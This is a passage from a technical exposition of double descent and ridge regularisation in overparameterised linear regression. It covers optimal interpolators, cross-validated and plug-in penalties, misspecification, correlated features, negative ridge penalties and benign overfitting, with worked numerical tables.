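The minimum-norm fit might be a poor choice among the weight vectors that fit the data exactly. In *On Optimal Interpolation in Linear Regression*, Oravkin and Rebeschini (2021) derived the best interpolator among those that are linear in the responses. It can depend on the covariance of the features, the SNR and the prior covariance of β, but not on β itself or the noise.

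If both the features and the prior on β are isotropic, the formula for the best interpolator reduces to X⁺y, the minimum-norm fit. The gap of 0.44 between the interpolator and ridge regression at an SNR of 4 and γ = 2 therefore comes from fitting the data exactly, and choosing different interpolating weights would not reduce it. With correlated features, the best interpolator generally differs from the minimum-norm one and can be much better.

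The "best possible interpolator" from earlier work has the lowest risk of any interpolator, but it is a purely theoretical benchmark because computing it requires both β and the noise. It adds to the true β the smallest correction that makes the fit pass through the noisy responses. With isotropic features this is β + X⁺ε, and its risk tends to σ²/(γ − 1).

At γ = 2 and σ² = 1 this floor is 1, well below ridge regression's risk of 2.56, but reaching it would require knowing β. The floor is more informative near the threshold. At an SNR of 4, it exceeds the risk of the best ridge fit for every γ between 1 and about 1.47. In that range, an analyst who knew β but had to interpolate the training data would predict worse than one who knew only the SNR and used ridge regression.

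### Choosing the penalty by cross-validation

The best penalty depends on the SNR, which is rarely known. Leave-one-out cross-validation can choose a penalty without it. For each candidate λ, it refits the model n times, leaving out a different sample each time, and averages the squared errors on the omitted samples.

Leave-one-out cross-validation needs only one fit for each λ, because the error on sample i when it is left out equals its ordinary residual divided by 1 − Sᵢᵢ, where S = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ is the matrix that turns the responses into fitted values. Generalised cross-validation replaces each Sᵢᵢ with the average of the diagonal entries of S.

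Hastie and colleagues show that, for isotropic features, the cross-validation error minus σ² converges to the limiting risk at every λ > 0, uniformly over any closed interval of penalties that excludes zero. If the interval contains λ*, choosing the λ in it with the smallest cross-validation error gives a fit whose risk converges to σ²γm(−λ*), the same limit as if the SNR were known. The theorem assumes that β is random with no preferred direction, and the risk is averaged over β. The result also holds for generalised cross-validation.

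The theorem concerns prediction risk, but an analyst might also care about the coefficients or the fit at the training points, and each goal could call for a different penalty. Han and Xu prove that choosing the penalty by generalised or k-fold cross-validation (which leaves out one of k blocks of data at a time) gives the optimal risk for all three. They also prove that this choice gives the shortest confidence intervals of a standard bias-corrected kind.

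For an interpolating fit, the shortcut formula breaks down because every residual is zero and every Sᵢᵢ is 1. Hastie and colleagues take the limit as λ goes to zero and find that the error on sample i when it is left out is

[(XXᵀ)⁻¹y]ᵢ / [(XXᵀ)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ.

This makes it possible to estimate the test error of a model that fits its training data perfectly. For the samples (1, 2) and (2, 3) with responses 5 and 7, the formula gives leave-one-out errors of 0.69 and −1. A direct check confirms the second error, since the fit to the first sample alone predicts 8 for the second. The average squared error is 0.74, but the weights that fit both samples, (−1, 3), have a risk of 13. Two samples are far too few for a useful estimate, and the guarantee applies only to large data sets.

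### Setting the penalty from an estimated SNR

Another approach is to estimate the SNR and plug it into λ* = γ/SNR. This needs less computation than trying many penalties, and the estimate doesn't have to be very accurate. For any penalty, the limiting risk of ridge regression is

r²λ²m′(−λ) + σ²γ(m(−λ) − λm′(−λ)),

where m′(−λ) is the average of 1/(eigenvalue + λ)². At an SNR of 4 and γ = 2, halving or doubling λ* raises the risk from 2.56 to about 2.61 or 2.62. At γ = 1 the same mistakes raise it from 1.56 to about 1.67. Larger mistakes are expensive there, particularly in the direction of too little shrinkage. A penalty ten times too large gives a risk of 2.54, and one ten times too small gives 3.01.

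Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, tested the plug-in approach on synthetic data. The features had unequal variances, the coefficient vector β had length 1 and a random direction, and the noise variance was 1. With 500 samples and 450 features, the best value of nλ was about 450. The formula gives exactly 450 with the true length of β and the true noise variance.

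The result was very different with estimated values. The length of β was estimated from a preliminary ridge fit with nλ = 1. In one of the two designs, the estimate was 5.4 instead of the true length, 1, which made the plug-in nλ about 20. The median test error was about 1.55, compared with 1.17 for the best penalty. Noise that no method can predict accounts for 1 of each figure, so the plug-in penalty roughly tripled the rest of the error. It still did much better than nλ = 1, the default in a popular software library, which gave about 2.5.

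The length of a barely regularised estimate overstates the signal strength because the estimate contains fitted noise as well as signal. In the isotropic model with r² = σ² = 1 and γ = 0.9, the squared length of the least-squares estimate tends to 10, so using it to estimate r² overstates the SNR by a factor of ten.

Timmermans and Alvarez propose an alternative that starts from a similar preliminary fit, then solves for the penalty that balances bias against variance, taking account of how the estimated β lines up with each singular direction. In the same experiment it gave an nλ of about 150, still three times too small, but the median test error was 1.23. With 20 samples, the simple plug-in rule was slightly better in this design. They tested only simulated data, none with many more features than samples, and did not compare their method with leave-one-out cross-validation.

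For isotropic features, a correction for the fitted noise is available even when p > n. The average squared response tends to r² + σ², and the squared length of the interpolating fit tends to r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1). Solving the two equations gives

σ² = (γ − 1)(γ‖β̂‖² − average of yᵢ²).

We can thus estimate the noise level from the interpolator's length, even though its residuals are all zero. At an SNR of 4 and γ = 2, the squared length is 3 and the average squared response is 5, which gives the true value, σ² = 2·3 − 5 = 1. With Gaussian data, the standard deviation of this estimate is about 0.46 for 200 samples and 0.15 for 2,000. The estimate is therefore rough in small data sets, but errors of this size usually add little risk when it is used to set the ridge penalty.

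## What if the model sees only part of the signal?

So far, the regression has included every feature that affects the response, but in practice an analyst rarely has them all. Hastie and colleagues therefore also study a misspecified model, meaning a linear model that includes only some of these features.

### Missing signal acts as noise

The response is now

yᵢ = xᵢᵀβ + wᵢᵀθ + εᵢ,

where xᵢ holds the p observed features and wᵢ holds the unobserved ones, with coefficients θ. All the features are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. The total signal strength is r² = ‖β‖² + ‖θ‖², and the observed features carry a share κ = ‖β‖²/r² of it. The SNR and the Wiener coefficient ω still refer to the total signal.

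Because the unobserved features are independent of the observed ones, nothing in X helps to predict wᵀθ. For the fit, this term is just more noise, with variance (1 − κ)r². Regressing y on X is therefore a well-specified problem with signal strength κr² and noise variance σ² + (1 − κ)r². The variance of the response is still r² + σ², so the share of it that the observed features can explain falls from ω to

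κr²/(r² + σ²) = κω.

This effective Wiener coefficient, κω, replaces ω in every threshold and in the formulas for R². Least squares beats predicting zero if γ < κω. An interpolating fit beats predicting zero only if κω > 1/2 and γ > κω/(2κω − 1).

At an SNR of 4, hiding a quarter of the signal lowers the coefficient κω from 0.8 to 0.6. To beat predicting zero, least squares then needs γ below 0.6 instead of 0.8, and an interpolating fit needs γ above 3 instead of 1.33. Such a fit can beat zero only if κω exceeds 1/2. Since ω is always below 1, this requires κ above 1/2, so an interpolating fit with access to less than half of the signal does worse than predicting zero, however low the measurement noise is.

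This argument requires the hidden features to be independent of the observed ones. If they are correlated, the observed features can predict part of the missing signal.

### The four parts of the risk

Hastie and colleagues measure the risk against the full regression function, including the part that depends on the unobserved features. In the proportional limit it converges to

r²(1 − κ) + (r²(1 − κ) + σ²)·γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1,

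r²(1 − κ) + r²κ(1 − 1/γ) + (r²(1 − κ) + σ²)/(γ − 1) when γ > 1.

The first term, r²(1 − κ), is the misspecification bias, the missing signal that no fit on X can predict. The second term is the ordinary bias, which is zero below the threshold. The last term combines the misspecification variance, which is the error from fitting the missing signal as if it were noise, with the ordinary variance, which comes from σ². The missing signal therefore raises the risk through both the first and last terms. The name "misspecification variance" comes from the preprint; in the 2022 *Annals of Statistics* version, Hastie and colleagues use "misspecification bias" for this part as well as for the first term.

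The theorem requires much the same conditions on the features as the one for the well-specified model. The number of unobserved features doesn't matter and may be infinite. The table splits the limiting risk into its parts for r² = 4 and σ² = 1, where the null risk is 4.

| γ | κ | Misspecification bias | Bias | Misspecification variance | Variance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
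| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

At any fixed γ, whether below or above 1, the risk is higher when the model sees only part of the signal. Misspecification can still move the lowest point of the risk curve beyond γ = 1, because small models miss part of the signal.

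### When more features bring more signal

Adding features should normally increase κ. Hastie and colleagues take as an example

1 − κ = (1 + γ)^(−a),

where a larger a means that the early features carry more of the signal. With 200 samples and a = 1, the first 200 features carry half of the signal and the first 1,000 carry five sixths. Since the total signal now stays fixed while the model grows, an analyst with one data set can move along this curve by adding columns.

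The effective Wiener coefficient shows when the lowest risk must lie beyond the threshold. As γ grows from zero, κ starts with slope a and then flattens, so κ is always below aγ. If aω ≤ 1, then κω < γ everywhere, and no least-squares fit below the threshold beats predicting zero. Since 1/ω = 1 + 1/SNR, this condition is

a ≤ 1 + 1/SNR.

If the SNR is also above 1, ω > 1/2. As the model gains features, κω eventually exceeds 1/2, and a large enough model beats predicting zero. The global minimum of the risk curve then lies beyond γ = 1. If the SNR is 1 or less, κω never reaches 1/2, and every interpolating fit is worse than predicting zero.

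The condition on a is sufficient but far from necessary. The next table gives the lowest limiting risk on each side of the threshold for r² = 5 and σ² = 1. For these values, the condition is a ≤ 1.2 and the null risk is 5.

| a | Signal missing at γ = 1 | Lowest risk for γ < 1 | Lowest risk for γ > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 5 (no features) | 4.91 at γ = 15.4 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 (no features) | 4.62 at γ = 5.3 |
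| 1.5 | 35% | 4.93 at γ = 0.10 | 4.33 at γ = 3.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 4.59 at γ = 0.21 | 4.09 at γ = 2.8 |
| 3 | 13% | 3.66 at γ = 0.34 | 3.76 at γ = 2.2 |
| 5 | 3% | 2.22 at γ = 0.41 | 3.52 at γ = 1.9 |

As a grows, the minimum risk falls on both sides of the interpolation threshold, but it falls much faster below the threshold. Above about a = 2.9, the best model below the threshold has lower risk than the best model above it. The curve for a = 2 shows full double descent: a shallow dip, a peak, and a second descent that goes lower than the dip.

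Even where the risk reaches a minimum beyond the threshold, the predictor can be weak. With a = 1 and γ = 5, the risk is 4.63, made up of a misspecification bias of 0.83, a bias of 3.33, a misspecification variance of 0.21 and a variance of 0.25. This is only 7.5% below the null risk. The observed features could explain about 69% of the response's variance, but the fit explains only about 6%. Most of the risk is bias, because with five features per sample the fit recovers only a fifth of the signal in the observed features.

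Cleaner measurements would not help much. With a = 1 and no measurement noise, the lowest risk, reached at γ = 3.73, is still 87% of the null risk because the missing signal acts as noise.

Ridge regression has lower risk than ridgeless regression on the same features. Its best penalty is γ divided by the effective SNR, which is κω/(1 − κω). With a = 1 and an SNR of 5, its risk reaches a minimum of 4.16 at γ ≈ 1.4, where the ridgeless risk is 10.6. Hastie and colleagues report that the best-tuned ridge fit generally has its minimum risk around γ = 1 in this model. An analyst can tune the penalty without knowing κ. Cross-validation measures prediction error directly, and the estimate of σ² from the interpolator's length includes both the noise and the missing signal, as the penalty formula requires.

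### A reversed inequality

In their summary of these curves, Hastie and colleagues define a break-even ratio γ₀ as the zero beyond the threshold of

(1 + x)^(−a)(2x − 1) + 1 − (1 − 1/SNR)x.

They then write that, for an SNR above 1, the interpolating fit beats the null risk if and only if γ < γ₀, but the inequality should be γ > γ₀. Rearranging the risk formula shows that the fit beats the null risk where this function is negative, which is to the right of its zero, γ₀. For a = 1, γ₀ is (2·SNR + 1)/(SNR − 1), or 2.75 at an SNR of 5. At that SNR, the risk is 6 at γ = 2 and 4.63 at γ = 5, against a null risk of 5.

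The printed condition also contradicts the summary's next sentence, which correctly puts the risk above the null risk just past the threshold. Hastie and colleagues left the error in the *Annals* version, but it doesn't affect their theorem or the condition a ≤ 1 + 1/SNR.

### Features picked at random

Belkin and colleagues study a problem with a fixed number D of independent Gaussian features, all of which may affect the response. The analyst picks p of them at random and fits the minimum-norm solution to those. On average, the chosen features carry a share κ = p/D of the signal. After subtracting σ² from their test error, the expected risk is

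((1 − p/D)r² + σ²)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1) − σ² for p ≤ n − 2,

r²(1 − n/D) + ((1 − p/D)r² + σ²)·n/(p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2.

If D > n + 1, the risk below the threshold rises with every added feature. In the proportional limit, beating the null risk there would require p/n < (p/D)ω. Cancelling p gives D < ωn, which cannot hold when D > n + 1. The best model below the threshold therefore has no features.

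Above the threshold, the risk falls with every added feature. The fit recovers a share n/p of the observed signal, which is a share p/D of the total, so it captures n/D of the total signal whatever the value of p. The noise falls because less of the signal is missing and the samples move farther apart. In the well-specified model, by contrast, the captured signal shrinks as p grows, so the risk eventually rises again.

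The lowest risk beyond the threshold is therefore at p = D, where the model sees everything. It beats predicting zero, and so every smaller model, exactly when

SNR > D/(D − n − 1).

With 100 features and 40 samples, the SNR must be above 1.69 for the fit to beat the null risk. With 50 features, it must be above 5.6. The reduction in risk is limited because the fit never captures more than n/D of the signal, where n is the number of samples and D is the number of features. With ten times as many features as samples, the fit removes less than 10% of the null risk.

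This is a double descent curve without the first descent. Bach (2024), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Double Descent for Linear Regression with Random Projections*, attributes the missing descent to the isotropic features, which make the model too simple to produce a U shape. Bach instead allows the original features to have unequal variances and fits the model on m random mixtures of all of them. When m < n, the bias is the product of one factor that falls as m grows and another that rises, and in many cases the risk is U-shaped. When m > n, bias and variance both fall as m grows, so using as many mixtures as possible is best in this range. As m grows, the risk approaches that of the minimum-norm fit on all the original features.

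### The most useful features first

Belkin and colleagues contrast random selection with what they call "prescient" selection, which adds features in decreasing order of βⱼ². Breiman and Freedman had already studied this ordering for p ≤ n. In the example, D = 100, n = 40, r² = 1, σ² = 1/25 (so the SNR is 25), and βⱼ² is proportional to 1/j². The table gives the values of the formulas for both orderings.

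| Features used | Signal share, random | Signal share, prescient | Risk, random | Risk, prescient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 | 14% | 96% | 1.36 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 30% | 99% | 3.17 | 0.19 |
| 53 | 53% | 99% | 2.30 | 0.40 |
| 70 | 70% | 99.7% | 1.07 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The prescient risk is lowest at 14 features, where it is about an eighth of the risk with all 100. Past the peak, it falls to a second minimum at 53 features, then rises because later features carry almost no signal and reduce the share of the signal that the fit can recover. Both orderings have the same risk at p = 100 because they use the same features there.

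The small model does best in this example because a few features carry most of the signal and the analyst knows which they are. A large a has the same effect in the polynomial model above. If all D coefficients were equal, the two selection rules would give the same curve, and the full model would be best at an SNR of 25.

The random-selection column averages over possible selections, and with these coefficients few individual selections come close to the average. The first feature alone accounts for 61% of the signal, so the outcome depends heavily on whether the draw includes it. Belkin and colleagues bound this variation in terms of the largest coefficient's share of the total length of β. The average is representative when there are many features with small coefficients, which is the setting they have in mind for "weak" features. They compare this setting with image and speech recognition,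 where individual features are weak but plentiful, and prescient selection with scientific work in which researchers choose each variable for a reason.

### Random Fourier series

Belkin and colleagues also analysed a version without noise in which X consists of randomly chosen rows and columns of a D × D Fourier matrix. They covered only p > n. Xu and colleagues later added noise and the case p < n. Write ρₙ = n/D and ρₚ = p/D, and let the signal strength be 1, so that the SNR is 1/σ². The limiting risk is

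1 − 2ρₚ + (1 + σ²)ρₚ(1 − ρₚ)/(ρₙ − ρₚ) when p < n,

1 − 2ρₙ + (1 + σ²)ρₙ(1 − ρₙ)/(ρₚ − ρₙ) when p > n.

Without noise, the second line equals the limit for randomly selected Gaussian features. The formula Belkin and colleagues printed for the Fourier case has an extra factor of p/D in the last term, although Xu and colleagues describe the two results as identical. The two formulas agree for the full model, where p = D and the factor equals 1.

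Above the threshold, the risk falls with every added feature until p = D, where the fit beats predicting zero only if the SNR is above 1. Xu and colleagues conclude that whether large models beat small ones depends on both the noise and the number of samples, and that large models usually do when there is little noise. Their formulas also imply that, for any ρₙ, the full model has the lowest risk on the whole curve when the SNR is above 1, and predicting zero has the lowest risk when the SNR is below 1.

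Unlike in the Gaussian model, the risk here can fall before it rises to the peak with randomly chosen features. This happens if the SNR is above 1 and ρₙ > (1 + σ²)/2. At an SNR of 25 with ρₙ = 0.8, the risk falls from 1 to 0.82 at ρₚ = 0.38, goes to infinity at ρₚ = 0.8 and drops to 0.23 with all the features. The early dip occurs because the columns of the full Fourier matrix are perpendicular. When the data include most of the rows, the observed and missing columns are still nearly perpendicular, so the missing signal disturbs the fit less than independent noise would.

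Xu and colleagues simulated their double descent curves at ρₙ = 1/4. That is too low for a dip, so with randomly chosen features the risk rises from the start. When they added features in order of usefulness, with coefficients proportional to 1/j² and no noise, the simulated curve showed both descents.

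## What if the features are correlated?

Isotropic features are rare in practice. Height and weight are correlated, and so are neighbouring pixels in a photograph. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features, with eigenvalues s₁, …, sₚ. Rotating the axes to point along the eigenvectors of Σ gives uncorrelated features with variances sᵢ. The rotation doesn't change the length of any weight vector, so the minimum-norm fit makes the same predictions as before. We can therefore treat correlated features as uncorrelated features with unequal variances.

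From here on, βᵢ is the coefficient along eigenvector i. The signal strength r² is still the variance of xᵀβ, which now equals s₁β₁² + … + sₚβₚ². The null risk is still r².

Below the interpolation threshold, the limiting risk is σ²γ/(1 − γ) even when the variances are unequal. Above it, the minimum-norm solution favours directions with large variance, because a small weight there changes the predictions a lot.

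### The general formula

For p > n, first find the positive number k that solves

s₁/(s₁ + k) + … + sₚ/(sₚ + k) = n,

and then compute

d₂ = s₁²/(s₁ + k)² + … + sₚ²/(sₚ + k)².

In the proportional limit, the risk of the ridgeless fit is the sum of

variance = σ²d₂/(n − d₂),

bias = k²·[β₁²s₁/(s₁ + k)² + … + βₚ²sₚ/(sₚ + k)²]·n/(n − d₂).

With isotropic features every sᵢ is 1. The first equation becomes p/(1 + k) = n, so k = γ − 1 and d₂ = n/γ. The variance is then σ²/(γ − 1) and the bias is r²(1 − 1/γ), as before.

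The number k acts as a ridge penalty. Averaged over data sets, the fit recovers a share sᵢ/(sᵢ + k) of βᵢ, the same share that ridge regression with penalty k would recover from unlimited data. The shares add up to n because the samples span n dimensions. The fit recovers almost all of βᵢ in directions where the variance sᵢ is well above k, and almost none where it is well below k.

The implicit ridge penalty comes from the low-variance directions, which the fit barely uses. The Gram matrix XXᵀ sums contributions from all p directions. When there are many low-variance directions, their contributions add up to roughly a constant times the identity matrix, which is the same kind of term that ridge regression adds to XXᵀ.

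The factor n/(n − d₂) in the bias appears because the signal that the fit misses also disturbs the part it captures, as unobserved features did in the misspecified model. This is easiest to see in the test error, which equals

(σ² + missed signal)·n/(n − d₂),

where the missed signal is k² times the bracket in the bias formula.

Hastie and colleagues prove the limit for features of the form x = Σ^(1/2)z, where the entries of z are independent and have a finite moment of order slightly above four. The eigenvalues of Σ must stay between two positive constants, and both their distribution and the distribution of the signal over them must converge. Their notation uses c₀ = 1/(γk) instead of k. The preprint's general variance formula is missing a factor of c₀, and without it the formula incorrectly gives σ²γ for isotropic features. The preprint also gives the isotropic c₀ as γ(γ − 1) instead of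 1/(γ(γ − 1)).

### Why one signal-to-noise ratio is not enough

Suppose there are 200 samples and 700 features, with variance 4 along 100 strong directions and 1/4 along 600 weak ones. Then k = 1, because 100·0.8 + 600·0.2 = 200. The fit recovers 80% of each strong coefficient and 20% of each weak one, so d₂ = 100·0.8² + 600·0.2² = 88.

The next table sets r² = 4 and σ² = 1, so the null risk and the SNR are both 4 in every row. The rows differ only in the location of the signal.

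| Where the signal lies | Bias | Variance | Ridgeless risk | Best ridge risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong directions only | 0.29 | 0.79 | 1.07 | 0.92 |
| Equal coefficients everywhere | 1.45 | 0.79 | 2.24 | 1.95 |
| Weak directions only | 4.57 | 0.79 | 5.36 | 3.97 |

With isotropic features, the same SNR and the same γ of 3.5, the ridgeless risk is 3.26.

The SNR at which interpolation starts to beat predicting zero also depends on where the signal lies. It is 0.85 if the signal lies in the strong directions and 1.23 if the coefficients are equal. If the signal lies in the weak directions, the bias alone exceeds the null risk, so interpolation is worse than predicting zero at any SNR.

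The signal is called aligned with the features when its coefficients are larger in the directions where the features vary more. Richards, Mourtada and Rosasco (2021), in *Asymptotics of Ridge(less) Regression under General Source Condition*, call aligned problems "easy" and misaligned ones "hard". They describe alignment with a function that gives the typical squared coefficient for each eigenvalue of the feature covariance. They also show that any fixed β has the same expected error as a random β drawn to match such a function, so β can be treated as random without loss of generality.

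If the coefficients are unrelated to the eigenvalues, the bias simplifies to ‖β‖²k/γ, and Hastie and colleagues find that the risk behaves much as it does for isotropic features.

### Many noisy measurements of a few hidden variables

Features often overlap because they have common causes. Hundreds of test questions may all reflect a few abilities. Hastie and colleagues model this with d hidden variables z, which are independent standard Gaussians. The response is y = θᵀz + ξ, and the analyst sees only p features, each of the form

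xⱼ = wⱼᵀz + uⱼ,

where wⱼ has length 1 and the measurement noise uⱼ has variance 1. Half of each feature's variance is therefore noise. They choose the vectors wⱼ so that together they cover all d hidden directions equally.

The covariance matrix then has d eigenvalues equal to 1 + p/d and p − d eigenvalues equal to 1. The coefficient vector β lies entirely in the span of the top d eigenvectors, so the alignment is perfect. The noise variance σ² is the variance of ξ plus ‖θ‖²d/(p + d), which is the variance of the part of θᵀz that p noisy features can't determine. If ξ is zero, the SNR is p/d. In this model, unlike the earlier ones, every added feature raises the SNR.

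The table applies the formula to 400 samples and 20 hidden variables, with ‖θ‖ = 1 and ξ = 0. Always predicting zero gives a test error of 1.

| Features | γ | SNR | Risk | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.091 | 0.182 |
| 440 | 1.1 | 22 | 0.437 | 0.481 |
| 800 | 2 | 40 | 0.027 | 0.051 |
| 1,600 | 4 | 80 | 0.0066 | 0.019 |
| 4,000 | 10 | 200 | 0.0031 | 0.0081 |
| 40,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.0026 | 0.0031 |

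The lowest test error below the threshold is 0.18. Above the threshold, the error falls to less than a fiftieth of that and never rises back towards the null error.

With the numbers above, the limiting risk for γ > 1 falls until about γ = 200 and then rises by less than 0.1%. The test error, which also includes the error from what the features can't determine, keeps falling. Hastie and colleagues slightly overstate the pattern when they observe from their plots, without a proof, that the risk falls for all γ > 1 and is lowest as γ goes to infinity.

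As features are added, most of the effect of the measurement noise averages out, and the fit approaches a ridge regression on the hidden variables with a total penalty nλ equal to d. When p is much larger than n, the measurement noise adds about p to each diagonal entry of XXᵀ, and the hidden variables contribute (p/d)ZZᵀ, where Z holds their values. Dividing both by p/d leaves ZZᵀ with about d added to each diagonal entry, which is the ridge penalty. Here the penalty is 20 and there are 400 samples, so the estimate shrinks by about 5%. This shrinkage adds about 0.05² = 0.0025 to the risk, nearly all of what remains. Hastie and colleagues trace the idea that feature noise acts as a ridge penalty to papers by Andrew Webb (1994) and Christopher Bishop (1995).

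### When the best penalty is zero or negative

The hidden-variable model also shows why adding a ridge penalty can hurt. The best total penalty for a regression on d isotropic variables is d/SNR, where the SNR here is ‖θ‖² divided by the variance of ξ. The measurement noise already acts as a penalty of d. If the SNR of the hidden regression is above 1, the interpolating fit already shrinks too much, and any added penalty makes it worse. Hastie and colleagues saw this in their plots, where λ → 0 gave the lowest risk of the penalties they tried when ξ had standard deviation 0.1 and there were many features.

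*On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) shows that extra features of pure noise act as a ridge penalty on the real ones. Here too, the best penalty to add is the usual optimum minus what the noise features already supply, so it can be zero or negative.

Dmitry Kobak and co-authors had reported in 2020 that the best ridge penalty for some real data sets is negative, and they proved that it can be for a model in which one direction has a much larger variance than the rest. A negative penalty rewards long weight vectors, which sounds senseless. Kim and Oh (2025), in *A Ridge Too Far*, point out that the penalised objective has a minimum only if −λ is smaller than the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n. For p > n that eigenvalue is zero, so no negative penalty qualifies. But the formula

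Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y

remains well defined as long as −λ is below the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ/n, which is positive. Negative ridge for p > n means this formula. The factors by which ridge regression multiplies the interpolator's singular components are then above 1, so the fit overshoots the training responses.

Wu and Xu, in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020), work out when this helps. Their risk formula covers every penalty at once. With a penalty λ, the expressions above still hold, except that k now solves

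k·[1 − (s₁/(s₁ + k) + … + sₚ/(sₚ + k))/n] = λ.

A positive penalty raises k and a negative one lowers it. Lowering k recovers more of the signal but adds more noise to the estimate. The best penalty is negative if the k that best balances these effects is below its value under interpolation.

In the example with 700 features, interpolation gives k = 1. If the signal lies in the strong directions, the best penalty is positive at an SNR of 4, zero at about 13.9 and negative above that. If the signal lies in the weak directions, the best penalty is positive at every SNR, even without noise. Wu and Xu find the same pattern in general, with a negative best penalty when the SNR is high and the signal is aligned with the features, and a positive one when the signal is misaligned. If the coefficients are unrelated to the eigenvalues, the best penalty is σ²p/(n‖β‖²), which is positive whenever there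 is noise.

Richards and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a model with strong and weak features like the one in the example. They find that at a finite SNR, interpolation can have a lower risk than ridge regression with any positive penalty. They also show that ridgeless regression with weak features added can match the best ridge fit on the strong features alone.

None of this happens when there are fewer features than samples. Wu and Xu prove that the best penalty is then never negative, because no unused directions are left to act as an implicit penalty. Kim and Oh do recommend negative adjustments in this range, but relative to a baseline that already shrinks the coefficients too much.

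The early results assumed that coefficients rise or fall steadily with the eigenvalues. Patil and colleagues replace this assumption with a weaker condition that compares how the signal and the variance are spread over the directions, and they allow for noise. In one of their examples, with γ = 10 and a high SNR, the best penalty is more negative than any that Wu and Xu's analysis covers.

A negative penalty is a crude correction because it is still the same in every direction. Wu and Xu also allow a different penalty for each direction. In many settings the best choice is to penalise each direction in inverse proportion to its expected squared coefficient, which doesn't require knowing the eigenvalues. In their noiseless example at γ = 2, this weighted ridge regression has a lower risk than ordinary ridge regression with any penalty, positive or negative. Analysts rarely know the expected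 squared coefficients, so Wu and Xu suggest a heuristic for choosing the weights without them.

### Scaling the interpolator up

With isotropic features, rescaling the fit by a single factor c could improve it, and the best c was never above 1, but with aligned features the best c can exceed 1. In the 700-feature example, if the SNR is 100, σ² = 1, and the whole signal lies in the strong directions, the null risk is 100.

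| Method | Risk |
|---|---|
| Ridgeless | 7.9 |
| Best ridge penalty, λ ≈ −0.18 | 6.4 |
| Ridgeless fit multiplied by 1.18 | 5.8 |

Scaling up helps in this example because the interpolator recovers only 80% of each strong coefficient. The best c is above 1 whenever the SNR exceeds 6.1, while the best ridge penalty is negative only when the SNR exceeds 13.9.

Freeman (2025) explains this geometrically. Without noise, the fit recovers the part of β that the samples capture and misses the rest, which is orthogonal to it. With isotropic features, the two parts therefore produce uncorrelated predictions, and scaling up the first can't make up for missing the second. With unequal variances, the two sets of predictions can be positively correlated. The fit then tends to make predictions that are too small, and multiplying it by a factor above 1 corrects part of the error.

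Freeman's theorems concern Gaussian features in a different limit, where p/n goes to infinity. Inflation lowers the expected risk if the signal aligns with the large eigenvalues more closely than a randomly oriented β would, by a margin that must grow with the noise. Under stronger conditions, inflation lowers the risk by a fixed proportion even as the SNR goes to zero. If the signal lies in directions that all have the same variance s, the best inflation factor is roughly the total variance of the features divided by ns.

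Freeman splits the data into many parts, adds up the minimum-norm fits of all but one, and uses the last part to estimate the scaling factor c. Freeman sums the fits instead of averaging them as usual because each small fit captures so little of β. In some cases the risk of this estimator goes to zero with the right scaling factor but stays constant without it.

Freeman repeated one of Kobak's experiments on real data with 2,000 features. The best inflated interpolator had a slightly lower test error than the best negative ridge fit (p = 0.03), and both beat plain interpolation. On another of Kobak's data sets, a positive ridge penalty was best and inflation didn't help. The theory doesn't cover non-Gaussian features, but inflation still worked in simulations with three skewed or heavy-tailed distributions, and it beat negative ridge regression in all three.

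### Benign overfitting

Under what conditions does fitting the noise exactly cost almost nothing? The variance is σ²d₂/(n − d₂), so d₂ must be much smaller than n. Directions with variance well above k each add nearly 1 to d₂. Suppose there are j of these, and j is much smaller than n. The remaining directions must then supply almost all of the n in the equation for k, so k is roughly their total variance divided by n. Their contribution to d₂ is the sum of sᵢ²/k², which makes

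d₂/n ≈ j/n + n/R, where R = (sum of the remaining sᵢ)²/(sum of their squares).

R is an effective rank, equal to the number of remaining directions if they all have the same variance and smaller if a few dominate. Interpolation adds little variance if there are far fewer strong directions than samples and the effective rank of the rest is far larger than n. The strong directions carry the signal, and the noise is spread over so many others that each gets little of it.

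Peter Bartlett and co-authors proved the result in *Benign overfitting in linear regression* (2020) without assuming that p and n grow in proportion. They set aside the top j eigenvalues, where j is the smallest number for which the remaining eigenvalues sum to at least a constant times n times the largest remaining one. If the largest eigenvalue overall stays bounded, the risk goes to zero when j/n, n/R and the sum of all the eigenvalues divided by n all go to zero. The last of these controls the bias.

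The last row of the hidden-variable table has 20 strong directions, 400 samples and about 40,000 weak directions. The approximation gives d₂/n ≈ 0.05 + 0.01, and the exact value is 0.054. Fitting the noise exactly adds less than 6% of σ² to the risk. The third condition fails because the sum of the eigenvalues divided by n is large. The bias is still small, because the strong eigenvalues grow along with the sum.

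Overfitting is not benign for many natural spectra. Take infinitely many features whose variances fall off as i^(−a) with a > 1. Replacing the sums with integrals gives d₂/n = 1 − 1/a, so the variance tends to σ²(a − 1). At a = 2 the fit adds as much error as the noise, even as n grows, and at a = 1.1 it adds a tenth as much. Since p is infinite, γ is infinite for every a and can't distinguish these cases.

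### Several peaks, and peaks elsewhere

The variance is large whenever d₂ is close to n, and with unequal variances this can happen at more than one γ. Suppose half the features are strong, with variance 1, and half are weak, with variance 0.0001. The variance of the fit is infinite at γ = 1, as usual. It falls to about 5σ² at γ = 1.5, rises to 50σ² at γ = 2 and falls back to 2σ² at γ = 3. At γ = 2 there are as many strong features as samples, so the strong features alone are at the interpolation threshold. The weak features add a little shrinkage, which keeps the second peak finite. If the weak features have variance v, the variance of the fit at γ = 2 is σ²(1 + v)/(2√v).

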